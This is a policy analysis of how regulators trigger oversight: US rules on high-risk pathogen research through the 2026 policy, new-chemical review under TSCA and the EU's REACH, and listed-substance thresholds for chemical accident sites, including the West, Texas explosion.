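When a progress report described hybrid viruses, NIH added its own trigger to the conditions for the grant's third year. EcoHealth had to stop work and report to the agency if an altered virus grew better than the original by more than a set amount. Because the trigger depended on a measurement, nobody had to argue about what the researchers had anticipated. But EcoHealth and its partners took the measurements, and NIH would learn of a result only if they reported it.

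In October 2021 NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had not promptly reported an experiment in which an altered virus made mice sicker. NIH also said the viruses in the experiment were too distantly related to SARS-CoV-2 to have caused the pandemic. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the experiment's data in April 2018. The HHS inspector general later found that EcoHealth had filed its fifth-year report almost two years late and that NIH had been slow to follow up. In January 2025 HHS barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years.

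### From the 2024 policy to the 2026 ban

In May 2024 the White House merged the earlier policies into one and finally defined "reasonably anticipated". An outcome counted if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", but not if they thought it technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy also covered many more organisms. COGR, an association of research universities, complained that it "vastly expands" the work needing review.

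On May 5, 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House 120 days to revise or replace the policy. Universities had already drawn up procedures for complying with the policy (Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, 2025). In June NIH gave grantees less than two weeks to report any of their work that met the order's definition (Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky 'gain of function' research 'effective immediately'*).

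The replacement came on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the list of agents with what it calls a "risk-based approach". It covers research on any microorganism that can harm people, animals or plants, spoil food, or damage equipment, if the research could have any of seven effects and could also lead to "significant negative societal consequences". The select-agent rules still apply.

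The consequences depend on how likely the outcome is:

| Likelihood of a listed effect | Result |
|---|---|
| The research seeks or achieves it, or has a "substantial risk" of doing so | No federal funding |
| The research "could potentially" result in it | Funding only after an independent body finds that the research is not in the banned category |
| Neither | No special review |

The policy keeps the 2024 definition of "has the potential" as "non-trivial likelihood". It does not define "substantial risk", although that phrase can determine whether a project is reviewed or banned. Under a footnote, reviewers should weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, against its possible harm. Whether a project is banned can therefore depend partly on its usefulness, which is even harder to predict than its effects.

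Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter rules, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu).

Agencies had 90 days to set up the independent review body and 120 days to issue guidance, so both deadlines had passed by mid-November. The government appears to have announced neither the body nor the guidance by early December 2026. Projects that NIH has flagged stay paused until both exist, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

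NIH also wants to change the trigger for its laboratory safety rules. The current rules apply to work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, a process-based trigger much like the older ones for crops. A draft that NIH (2026) published in August would extend the rules to work with natural organisms that cause disease in humans.

### Who makes the first judgment

Under the dual-use policies, the researcher first identified work that might qualify, and the institution then assessed it. The 2017 framework relied on the funding agency to refer proposals, but the agency learned what an experiment involved mainly from the applicant. Under the 2026 policy, researchers again make the first decision, and must state in writing whether their proposal meets either definition. Their institution certifies the answer, and any funding agency considering the proposal checks it.

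Researchers know the most about their own experiments, so a regulator needs their judgment. But a researcher who answers "yes" faces extra paperwork, a review that may take 90 days and possibly the loss of the project, while one who answers "no" can usually carry on. Even an honest scientist may lean towards "no" in a doubtful case, and the institution that checks the answer also wants the grant. Errors are therefore likely to be false negatives, which are hard to discover because a "no" isn't reviewed further.

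The 2026 policy tries to correct this with audits and penalties. The independent body may audit up to 25% of negative answers each year. Even then, a random audit would miss three out of four wrong answers, though the funding agency's own check might catch some. A deliberately false answer, or a failure to recognise and report a banned result that nobody had expected, can lead to the loss of federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The penalty for missing an unexpected result gives cautious researchers a reason to avoid borderline work.

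Congress could take the decision away from the agencies that fund the research. Bills introduced in 2025 would create an independent board with power over federal funding for high-risk projects. The board would still depend on applicants to describe their work accurately, and it would not reach laboratories that take no federal money. White House officials could not tell GAO how much enhanced-pathogen research is privately funded. The 2026 policy only encourages laboratories without federal funding to adopt similar procedures.

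### The complaint about delayed research

Virologists argue that broad tests of expected effects cover research that protects people. In early 2023 more than 150 of them signed a commentary warning that excessive rules could hold back vaccines and pandemic preparation. Part of their concern is that surveillance depends on research the rules can cover. Officials tracking bird flu watch for mutations that might help it spread between people, and they need laboratory research to know which mutations matter.

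The funding pauses provide some evidence for this complaint. The 2014 pause applied to 21 projects, and NIH let 10 of them resume while it was still in force. 虎嗅网 reports that the 2025 suspension stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Critics object that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic. The suspension also halted some antibody studies. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, believes the 2026 policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general.

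HHS's preparedness office, ASPR, says in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the policy is not intended to impede basic or applied research and does not prohibit medical countermeasures. The policy also provides for faster reviews, within 30 days, in declared emergencies or for work critical to national security. The 2017 framework gave researchers a firmer assurance because it explicitly excluded surveillance and vaccine production. Under the new policy, no review can release the paused projects until the new body is running.

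Supporters of strict rules also question how much society loses when this research stops. GAO interviewed eight experts, chosen to represent a range of opinions. Four said that research enhancing dangerous pathogens had helped produce vaccines and treatments, and four disagreed. Seven agreed that it can pose safety and security risks. Seven could not name any illness or outbreak that it had definitely caused, while the other expert was convinced that it had caused the COVID-19 pandemic.

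## New chemicals, with notice before manufacture and duties that rise with tonnage

The pathogen policies depend on a researcher recognising a dangerous experiment in advance. Under US chemicals law, a company must first determine whether its chemical is new, which is easier to judge. If it is new, the company must notify EPA before making it, even if nobody suspects harm. The European Union instead requires companies to supply safety data once they make or import a tonne of a chemical a year, and more data as the tonnage grows.

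### The premanufacture notice

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in 1976 to cover industrial chemicals. The Act leaves out pesticides, food, drugs and cosmetics, which have their own laws. Section 5 creates a notification duty that works as follows:

1. The company checks the TSCA Inventory, EPA's list of chemicals in US commerce. A chemical that is not on the list is new.
2. At least 90 days before making or importing the chemical, the company sends EPA a premanufacture notice. According to EPA, the notice must describe the chemical's structure, production process, expected volume, intended use, releases and human exposure, and include any test data that the company already has.
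3. EPA screens the chemical and examines the more worrying ones in depth.
4. EPA clears the chemical, restricts it or asks for more information.
5. Once production starts, the company tells EPA, which adds the chemical to the Inventory. Other companies can then usually make it without filing a notice.

The law doesn't require a company to test a chemical before filing a notice. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005) reported EPA's estimate that only about 15% of notices included health or safety test data. Some tests cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or take more than a year, and a company that gets a bad result has to share it.

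EPA therefore predicts most chemicals' toxicity by comparing them with tested chemicals of similar structure. The predictions vary in accuracy. In a 2001 study by the paint maker PPG Industries, EPA's models were highly accurate about which polymers would poison rainbow trout, but wrong about the effect on algae in roughly a quarter of cases. EPA officials told GAO that the models err towards false positives. The evidence for that is limited, because the officials also said that nobody had validated the models' overall accuracy for regulatory use.

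EPA estimates exposure from the company's own forecasts. A company that predicts sales of 5 tonnes a year can generally sell 500 later without filing again. EPA can prevent this by issuing a "significant new use rule", which requires a new notice before anyone uses the chemical in a way the rule specifies. By 2005, EPA had issued these rules for about 570 of the 32,000 new chemicals companies had submitted.

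### From silence as consent to a required finding

Before 2016, a company could start making a new chemical when the review period ran out, unless EPA had acted to stop it. EPA could restrict a chemical while waiting for data, but it first had to find that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies would produce a lot of it and expose many people or much of the environment to it.

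GAO found that by 2005, reviews had led to some action on more than 3,500 of the 32,000 chemicals, or about 11%. The most common outcome was that the company withdrew its notice, sometimes after hearing that EPA planned to impose controls. EPA had issued orders for more than 1,200 chemicals but had used its strongest power, for chemicals that *would* pose an unreasonable risk, only four times. The share stayed low until the law changed. EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* lists 40,151 notices, and the orders, new use rules and withdrawals add up to about 13% of that number.

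In 2016 Congress changed the law so that a new chemical can no longer go on the market until EPA has decided on its risks, as EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024) explains. EPA must consider reasonably foreseen uses as well as those the company intends. If it finds that a chemical is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk", the company can start making it at once. If EPA finds that the chemical may present such a risk, or that it has too little information to judge, it must impose controls. If EPA misses its deadline, it refunds the company's fee, but the company still has to wait for the decision.

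Far more new chemicals now face restrictions. *Pesticides and Chemicals 2025 Annual Report*, a review by Prero, Culleen and other lawyers in the field, found that 84% of the decisions EPA made in fiscal year 2025 resulted in some form of regulation. This figure is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, which are shares of all notices and include withdrawals. The more likely explanation for the increase is that EPA used to let a chemical through when data were missing and now has to restrict it. New chemicals are unlikely to have become several times more dangerous.

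Neither figure measures how many new chemicals are harmful. The 11% excludes any harmful chemicals that the models failed to flag, and the 84% includes chemicals that EPA restricted because it knew too little about them.

### The argument about delay

The stricter duty has slowed reviews. GAO (2023) found that EPA typically met the 90-day limit in less than 10% of the reviews it completed between 2017 and 2022. On June 1, 2026, the backlog was 571 submissions, down from 584 in January, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026). The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, says in *The Foundation Is Set* (2026) that more than 300 chemicals have waited over a year.

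EPA took less than six months on average to decide the 18 notices that it both received and decided in fiscal year 2025, which Prero and colleagues see as a promising sign. But no case in that group could have taken more than a year, and the average excludes every notice from that year that is still undecided.

GAO interviewed 19 manufacturers for *New Chemicals Program* (2025), and 16 reported delays. Eleven said EPA's process had harmed relations with customers, ten said it had cost them money, and four said it had hurt innovation. The sample was too small to represent the industry, and GAO did not independently check all the companies' statements.

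Six of the companies also complained that the process favors existing chemicals over new ones. A customer who can't buy the new chemical will probably keep using an old one, which may be more harmful and may never have been reviewed. Delaying a safer substitute then does harm as well as costing money, and an agency that counts only the new chemical's risks will overlook that harm. It is unclear how often this happens, because nobody systematically compares the delayed chemicals with those they would replace.

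Industry also objects to the cost. EPA raised the fee for a premanufacture notice from $2,500 to $16,000 in October 2018, and the American Chemistry Council's *Tracking Progress* says that filings in 2019 fell to about half the 2018 rate. The fee can explain only part of the longer decline, because filings had already fallen from about 49 a month in fiscal year 2015 (589 in total) to about 28 a month in 2017 and 2018, before the increase. The stricter reviews may have deterred some companies, which would be a loss only if their chemicals were harmless or better than the alternatives.

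The Environmental Defense Fund blames the delays partly on companies. It says they often send information late, sometimes to challenge EPA's findings, and that staff then have to redo their assessments. EPA blames a shortage of money and people. Michal Freedhoff, then head of its chemicals office, wrote in December 2024 that even "robust strategic plans" would be useless without resources, according to Manufacturing Dive. GAO put more weight on management and found that the new chemicals division did not follow most of the recommended practices for running a federal programme.

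These explanations can all be true, and none of them shows that the notification duty itself is a mistake. When Congress required EPA to make a finding on every notice, it turned a trigger that mostly informed the agency into one that holds up production. A small staff can screen hundreds of notices a year if it needs to act on only a tenth of them, but justifying a decision on every one takes far more people or much better data from companies.

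### The low-volume exemption

A company that plans to make no more than 10,000 kg of a new chemical a year can apply for an exemption from the full notice. EPA then has 30 days to review the chemical instead of 90, and it can refuse the exemption. The tonnage limit was 1,000 kg until 1995.

Exemptions have become more important as full reviews have slowed. In fiscal year 2024, EPA received 242 requests for exemptions of all kinds and 192 full notices for new chemicals. In 2015, full notices had outnumbered requests for the low-volume exemption by roughly three to two. Some companies may be keeping their volumes low to get a faster answer, a form of bunching. More new chemicals may also be specialised products with small markets.

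The exemption worked poorly for PFAS, a family of thousands of fluorine-based chemicals used in products such as non-stick coatings and firefighting foam. Many PFAS hardly break down in nature, and some are harmful at very low concentrations. EPA granted more than 600 low-volume exemptions for PFAS before changing its policy. Production at the maximum allowed under every exemption would have totalled 6,000 tonnes a year, though actual production was presumably much lower. But even small amounts of a persistent chemical build up as each year's releases add to earlier ones, and an annual volume limit does not account for this.

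In December 2024 EPA made all PFAS ineligible for the exemption. Environmental and labour groups sued the following month, arguing among other things that the new rules could still allow fast approval of some persistent, toxic chemicals.

### The 62,000 chemicals already in use

Companies did not have to file notices for chemicals already on the market. About 62,000 were in commerce when EPA began its reviews in 1979, and the agency listed them all on the Inventory as existing chemicals.

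Exempting the 62,000 chemicals already on sale in the 1970s was practical, because reviewing them all at EPA's 2025 pace of 135 completed reviews a year would take about 460 years. But being on sale was no evidence of safety, since asbestos was on sale too.

EPA's other powers over existing chemicals were hard to use. Before ordering a company to test a chemical, EPA had to find that it might pose an unreasonable risk, or that production and exposure were substantial. EPA often couldn't make either finding because it lacked the data that the test was meant to provide. By 2005 it had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals and had reviewed about 2% of them internally. It had used its main power to restrict existing chemicals on only five substances or groups of substances.

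GAO's report also describes a 1998 EPA study of 2,863 chemicals that companies produced or imported in amounts above a million pounds a year. Only 7% had public data on all six basic properties needed for a first assessment, and 43% had none on any of them. These were some of the most heavily used chemicals in the country, so the exemption had left out many to which exposure could have been high.

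The 2016 amendments require EPA to evaluate existing chemicals in order of priority. According to Prero and colleagues, 38 chemicals were at some stage of evaluation or control by the end of 2025.

### PFOA and the duty to report substantial risks

Section 8(e) of TSCA requires a company to tell EPA immediately if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that its chemical, whether new or existing, presents a substantial risk. The company does not have to test the chemical, but EPA should at least learn of any such evidence the company already has.

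The best-known test of this duty involved PFOA, a type of PFAS that DuPont used to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. DuPont had used PFOA there since the early 1950s, so it was an existing chemical and never went through section 5 review.

In 1981 DuPont tested the blood of pregnant workers and their babies, and found that PFOA could pass from mother to fetus. From 1984 it also found PFOA in drinking water near the plant. It did not send EPA these results. EPA learned of them in 2001 from a lawyer for local residents who were suing the company.

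EPA filed a complaint against DuPont in 2004, and the company settled in December 2005 without admitting liability. It agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty, the largest EPA had ever obtained through its own administrative process, and to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. In 2012 an independent panel of scientists, set up under a settlement with residents, found probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. DuPont and its spin-off Chemours agreed in 2017 to pay about $671 million to settle some 3,550 injury claims, roughly 40 times the cost of the EPA settlement.

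DuPont had argued that the law did not require it to report the information. The words "reasonably supports" and "substantial" left room for that argument, much as "reasonably anticipated" did in pathogen research. DuPont was also the first to judge whether its own data had to be reported, and admitting that they did would have invited regulation of a profitable product. EPA could not easily check, because it did not know the tests existed.

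Other companies had failed to report information. In 1991 EPA offered reduced and capped penalties to companies that searched their files for reports they should have sent, and they handed over more than 10,000 reports. The duty to report produced useful information, but much of it arrived only after an amnesty or a lawsuit.

### Tonnage bands in the European Union

The EU's REACH regulation (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), which took effect in 2007, covers existing chemicals as well as new ones. It makes companies responsible for producing data on them, under the slogan "no data, no market". Companies had until 2010 to register the existing chemicals they sold in the largest amounts, and until 2018 for those sold in the smallest.

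The amount of data a company must provide depends on how much of the chemical it makes or imports in a year. The table uses an invented solvent as an example and shows what is required as one manufacturer's sales grow. Each row lists the main additions to the row above. A company can sometimes use other evidence in place of a test.

| Yearly volume | What the manufacturer must add |
|---|---|
| Under 1 tonne | No registration, though labelling rules still apply |
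| 1 tonne | Registration, with basic tests for irritation, allergy, gene mutations, short-term toxicity and how readily the solvent breaks down |
| 10 tonnes | A 28-day toxicity study, a screening test for effects on reproduction, and a report on how people can use the solvent safely |
| 100 tonnes | A 90-day toxicity study, a study of harm to the developing fetus, and long-term tests on aquatic life |
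| 1,000 tonnes | A fetal development study in a second species, a fuller study of reproduction and, in some cases, a cancer study |

A manufacturer can normally start selling the solvent three weeks after submitting a complete registration, so the initial delay is much shorter than under a US review. If sales later rise from 8 to 12 tonnes, the manufacturer has to supply the data for the next band. In the United States, the same increase would usually bring no new requirements unless EPA had written a rule or order for that chemical. Before starting the long animal studies in the top two bands, the manufacturer sends a proposal to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which decides whether the tests are necessary.

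Tonnage is a proxy for exposure because people are more likely to come into contact with a chemical that companies make in large amounts. It also reflects what a company can afford. A study costing hundreds of thousands of euros could end the sale of a product that earns little, but it adds only slightly to the cost of one sold by the thousand tonnes.

### What the European dossiers contained

ECHA checks that each registration is complete when it arrives, but examines the quality of the data in only a share of the dossiers. In 2018 it found important safety information missing from about three-quarters of the dossiers it examined closely. ECHA tends to choose dossiers that look deficient, so that rate cannot be applied to all registrations. Still, it suggests that many companies had registered without providing all the safety information required.

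The EU later raised the share of registrations that ECHA must check from 5% to 20%. By the end of 2023, it had checked about a fifth of all full registrations. A company can usually go on selling a chemical while it gathers the missing data, so in practice the rule is less strict than "no data, no market".

Even a perfect dossier would contain only the data its tonnage band requires. Endocrinologists object that some chemicals interfere with hormones at very low doses, and that a few may have effects at low doses that are absent at high ones. A manufacturer selling 5 tonnes of such a chemical would not have to run even the 28-day study. The bands also apply to each company separately. If 20 companies each import 900 kg of the same substance, 18 tonnes enter the EU and none of the companies has to register it.

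REACH partly addresses this criticism with triggers that depend on a chemical's properties. ECHA can identify a "substance of very high concern", such as one that causes cancer or disrupts hormones. The EU can then restrict the substance or require companies to get authorisation to use it, whatever the tonnage. But regulators need evidence to identify such a substance, and REACH requires little of the testing that would provide it when a chemical is sold in small amounts. The tonnage bands therefore still affect which hazards regulators can identify.

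Regulators could instead require a few inexpensive tests at every volume and order longer studies when the results look worrying. That would catch more hazards among low-volume chemicals, but only if the cheap tests can detect them, and tests for hormonal effects are less well developed than tests for gene mutations.

### Proposed changes

The European Commission promised in 2020 to revise REACH but has repeatedly postponed its proposal, so the existing tonnage bands remain in force. In September 2025 its internal review board rejected the assessment supporting a draft, and the Commission missed its end-of-year target for publishing a proposal. The ideas it had discussed included making registrations expire after ten years and cancelling those of companies that fail to correct their dossiers. Both would address the missing data more directly than changing the tonnage bands would.

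*House GOP unveils sweeping chemical law reforms* (Borst, 2026) reports that US House Republicans published a draft bill in January 2026 that would make it harder for EPA to take extra time over a review. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) would also narrow the uses that EPA considers. EPA must now consider any use that is "reasonably foreseen". Under the draft, it would consider an unintended use that is not yet known to occur only if that use was "more likely than not" to occur.

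EPA could then clear a chemical without considering a dangerous use with a 40% chance of happening. "More likely than not" is a demanding threshold when a missed danger could do great harm, as in pathogen research. The narrower test would speed up reviews and reduce restrictions on uses that never occur, but EPA would depend more on significant new use rules to catch the uses it left out.

A Senate draft from February focused on new chemicals and would have extended EPA's power to collect fees by 20 years (Bloomberg Law, *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program*, 2026). In August, more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged senators not to weaken the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), saying this would put children at greater risk (SEJ, *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk*, 2026).

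Congress then put off amending the law as the midterm elections approached. It extended EPA's fee authority only until December 11, 2026 (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*). After the elections, Aidala (2026, *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*) thought the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees but would probably not make larger changes. The fees pay for about a quarter of the programme, so if they lapsed, EPA would have to make the same number of findings with less money.

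## Hazardous chemical sites, with listed substances and threshold quantities

REACH's thresholds depend on how many tonnes of a chemical a company makes or imports in a year. The thresholds in industrial accident rules depend on how much a site holds at any one time, because that is roughly the amount that could burn, explode or escape at once. These rules cover a site if it holds a listed substance in at least the amount set for that substance, so an operator can usually tell whether its site is covered by checking its stock against a table.

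### The American and European lists

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate gas, which killed some 2,000 people within a short time. After Bhopal and several other disasters, Congress told two agencies in 1990 to write rules on chemical accidents:

- The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects workers, issued its Process Safety Management standard in 1992. The standard lists 137 chemicals and also covers flammable liquids and gases as a class, from 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) upwards.
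- EPA issued its Risk Management Program rule in 1996 to protect people living near a site as well. It has one list of toxic substances and one of flammable substances.

Both rules require companies to work out what could go wrong and take steps to prevent it. EPA requires less of a site if its worst possible release would not affect the public and it has had no accident with serious effects off site in five years. This reduces the burden on low-risk sites that the rule covers, without raising the threshold.

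The European Union's Seveso III directive has applied since June 2015. It is named after an Italian town near which a chemical reactor released dioxin in 1976. The directive sets a lower and an upper threshold quantity for most of the substances it lists. A site that reaches the lower threshold must notify the authorities and write a policy for preventing major accidents. A site that reaches the upper threshold must also produce a detailed safety report and an emergency plan.

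| Substance | Lower tier (tonnes) | Upper tier (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Phosgene | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Chlorine | 10 | 25 |
| Ammonia | 50 | 200 |
| Ammonium nitrate, fertiliser grade | 1,250 | 5,000 |
| Petrol and similar fuels | 2,500 | 25,000 |

The directive covers hazard categories, such as explosives and the most acutely toxic substances, in addition to 48 named entries. EU labelling law determines which category a substance belongs to, so a new substance can come under the directive without anyone amending the list. In the American rules, only OSHA's class of flammables works this way.

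### The addition rule

A site might hold several dangerous substances, each just under its own threshold. Seveso III deals with this by adding up fractions. If no single substance reaches its threshold, the site still comes under the directive when

q1/Q1 + q2/Q2 + ... ≥ 1

where each *q* is the amount of a substance on the site and each *Q* is the threshold for that substance.

Suppose a site holds 30 tonnes of ammonia, which has a threshold of 50, and 6 tonnes of chlorine, which has a threshold of 10. The fractions of the thresholds add up to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the directive applies, although neither substance reaches its threshold alone. With the upper-tier thresholds, the sum is 30/200 + 6/25 = 0.39, so the site has only lower-tier duties.

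Operators calculate separate sums for health hazards, physical hazards such as fire and explosion, and environmental hazards. The directive applies if any sum reaches 1. Operators count the largest amount of each substance likely to be present at any one time. They can leave out a substance if the site holds no more than 2% of its threshold (200 kg for chlorine) and stores it where it could not set off a major accident elsewhere on the site. According to a draft answer from the European Commission (2016), even briefly exceeding a threshold can bring a site under the directive.

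The addition rule treats each substance as a separate danger. Chlorine and ammonia react with each other and can form an explosive compound, but the sum is 1.2 whether the two tanks are side by side or at opposite ends of the site.

### The study of 167 reactive incidents

The best available count of false negatives for the American lists covers uncontrolled chemical reactions. It comes from the Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but can't issue rules or fines. Its staff searched more than 40 sources, including government databases, technical literature and news reports, for reactions that occurred between January 1980 and June 2001. They counted only incidents with serious consequences, such as injuries, evacuations or major property damage, and excluded ordinary fires and incidents in transport, laboratories and explosives factories.

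The Chemical Safety Board's *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) reported 167 incidents, 48 of which killed a total of 108 people. It then checked the chemicals involved against the two federal rules:

| | OSHA's rule | EPA's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical covered | 30% | 20% |
| Chemical not covered | 50% | 60% |
| Not possible to tell | 20% | 20% |

OSHA's rule missed between 50% and 70% of the incidents, and EPA's missed between 60% and 80%, depending on how the unknown cases are counted. The true figures may be higher, because the Board could check only whether a rule covered the chemical, not whether the site held enough of it for the rule to apply.

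But these percentages are probably higher than they would be for a sample that included ordinary fires and toxic leaks, because the Board studied reactions, which the lists cover badly. Many of the incidents also happened before either rule existed, so the study tests the lists against past events rather than counting accidents that escaped a rule in force. It also does not measure false positives.

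The Chemical Safety Board's *Incident Data* (2003) calls the count of 167 incidents "almost certainly an underestimate" and warns against using the data to calculate rates or trends. OSHA's database contained 70% of the incidents but did not label any of them as reactive. EPA had received reports of only a quarter of the incidents that happened between mid-1994 and mid-1999.

According to the study, the lists missed so much because of how the agencies chose chemicals. EPA listed none for their reactivity. OSHA took its 38 highly reactive chemicals from a 1975 publication by the National Fire Protection Association, which rates reactivity from 0 (stable) to 4 (readily explosive). OSHA listed chemicals rated 3 or 4, but chemicals with those ratings were involved in only about 10% of the incidents. Nearly 60% involved chemicals that were rated 0 or had no rating.

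The association had designed the ratings to help emergency crews, and they mostly describe how a substance behaves by itself. Contact between incompatible chemicals caused 36% of the incidents. Labour unions had asked OSHA to add every substance rated 1 or 2, but the Board calculated that this would still have covered fewer than half of the incidents.

Published literature had already described the hazard in more than 90% of the incidents. Requiring companies to look up known reactions might therefore prevent more accidents than listing more substances, if the companies act on what they find.

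Accidents also happened with listed chemicals. In 1999, hydroxylamine, which was on OSHA's list, exploded near Allentown, Pennsylvania, while a company called Concept Sciences was making its first full-scale batch. The explosion killed five people, including a member of the public. The Board found that the company had not properly evaluated the danger.

### The explosion at West, Texas

The West Fertilizer Company sold fertiliser to farmers in the town of West, Texas. On the evening of April 17, 2013, a fire broke out in its warehouse, where wooden bins held up to 120,000 pounds (54 tonnes) of ammonium nitrate. The ammonium nitrate detonated, killing 12 emergency responders and three members of the public and injuring more than 260 people. Four school buildings, a nursing home and an apartment complex stood nearby.

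Ammonium nitrate is a common fertiliser that can explode when heated or contaminated. Explosions of it killed more than 500 people at Oppau, Germany, in 1921 and again at Texas City in 1947. The Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016) explains that, despite these disasters, none of the federal rules that might have made the company's warehouse safer had done so.

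EPA's rule did not list ammonium nitrate, but it did cover the company's tanks of ammonia, a different fertiliser. The company therefore had a risk management plan for the tanks, which considered toxic leaks, equipment failure and earthquakes, but not fire or explosion.

OSHA's process-safety rule did not list ammonium nitrate either, although the chemical had a rating of 3 and so met the test OSHA had used for reactive chemicals. OSHA considered adding it in the late 1990s but gave other work priority. The company's 34,000 pounds of ammonia exceeded the rule's threshold of 10,000 pounds, but the rule exempted retailers. That exemption was originally meant for places like petrol stations, which sell in small quantities, but OSHA had come to apply it to any business that earned more than half its income by selling directly to end users. The company qualified because its customers were mostly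 farmers.

The third rule was the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a security programme that the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2007. It required sites to notify the department if they held any of 322 chemicals above set amounts. The threshold for packaged ammonium nitrate was 2,000 pounds, and the company had about 60 times that much. The company did not notify the department until after the explosion, and the department had not known about its ammonium nitrate before then.

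An older OSHA standard that set conditions for storing ammonium nitrate did apply to the warehouse. But its title was "Explosives and Blasting Agents", and many people in the fertiliser business did not realise that it covered them. The industry's main trade association had told EPA in 1997 that the standard did not apply to fertiliser sites unless they also handled explosives. OSHA had last inspected the West site in 1985. After the explosion it issued 24 citations, nine of them for serious violations of the storage rules.

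Listing ammonium nitrate would therefore have closed only some of the gaps. It would not have made the company file its security form or sent an inspector to the warehouse. Telling the company about its duties might have helped, because it had promptly fixed other problems that inspectors pointed out.

Seveso III lists ammonium nitrate but might not have covered the West site either. The warehouse's 54 tonnes were only 4% of the lower-tier threshold for fertiliser grade. Adding the most ammonia the Board found the site had ever held, about 24.5 tonnes, brings the sum of the threshold fractions to 0.53, below the 1 needed for coverage. If the fertiliser had failed the EU's detonation test, however, the thresholds would have dropped to 10 and 50 tonnes, putting the warehouse in the upper tier.

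### What changed afterwards

In January 2016 the Chemical Safety Board recommended that EPA add ammonium nitrate to its list, and that OSHA either do the same or rewrite its old storage standard. About 1,350 American sites had reported holding ammonium nitrate above the security programme's thresholds, so a listing could have affected many businesses that had never had an explosion. But Claims Journal's *Fed Agency Says 80 Dangerous Texas Plants Pose Risk to Public Centers* (2016) reported the Board's finding that 80 Texas plants stored more than 5 tons each, and that about half of them were similar to West Fertilizer.

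Neither EPA nor OSHA appears to have listed ammonium nitrate by late 2026. EPA told the Chemical Safety Board (2023) that it intended to evaluate listing the chemical in a future action, but its next amendments, in 2024, did not add it. The Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* records that in 2021, 19 years after the Board's study, OSHA was still considering how its process-safety rule should deal with reactive hazards. Texas passed new laws, but The Texas Tribune (2016) reported that the Board found the state's efforts "not entirely adequate".

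OSHA clarified its storage standard for inspectors in 2014, and in July 2015 it issued a memorandum that narrowed the retail exemption. The fertiliser industry said the memorandum would bring more than 3,800 sites under the process-safety rule. The Agricultural Retailers Association, quoted by the Texas Farm Bureau, put the cost at more than $100 million, or about $26,000 a site. The Board had argued in its report on West that a safety analysis of the ammonia tanks there would probably have drawn attention to the ammonium nitrate stored close by. The association responded that the change would make nobody safer, because the tanks had withstood the blast. The Board's argument is plausible, but requiring a safety analysis of ammonia tanks is an indirect way to regulate ammonium nitrate. In 2016 a federal appeals court threw out the memorandum because OSHA had not first asked for public comment.

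By September 2015 the security programme had received more than 50,000 forms, including repeat filings from some sites, and had classed 3,182 sites as high-risk. A broad trigger imposed a small duty on many sites, and officials then chose the few that needed controls. The programme's legal authority ran out on July 28, 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate. The department could then no longer require sites to report their chemicals or accept inspections, and Congress had still not restored the programme two years later.

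EPA's rule has changed direction several times. According to EPA, most of the stricter requirements it issued in 2017 never took effect, and it withdrew or softened many of them in 2019. EPA tightened the rule again in 2024, but in February 2026 it proposed to loosen it in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). Among other changes, existing sites would no longer have to study safer technologies, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Proposed to Revise Its Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). EPA expects the proposal to save companies about $240 million a year.

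The Chemical Safety Board (2026) called the proposal "a significant step backwards". EPA wants to remove burdens where no specific data show that they reduce accidents, but such data are hard to produce when records are as poor as the Board found them in 2002. In August, the law firm Spencer Fane (2026) expected a final rule before the end of the year. The dispute is about what covered sites must do, and the proposal would not extend the rule to unlisted substances.

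### Why agencies have kept their lists

In 2002 the US Chemical Safety Board concluded that lists were "an inadequate approach" to reactive hazards. It asked OSHA to adopt objective criteria, such as how much heat a reaction gives off, and asked EPA to cover dangerous combinations of chemicals. OSHA chose to raise awareness instead of changing its rule, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *US CSB continues to call for stronger rules on reactive chemicals*.

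EPA objected partly because the Clean Air Act requires it to publish a "list of substances", which it reads as ruling out broad classes. It also said it lacked the technical information to define a reactive substance. Toxicity and flammability are properties of a substance that a laboratory can measure, but reactivity depends on temperature, pressure, quantity, impurities and the other chemicals present.

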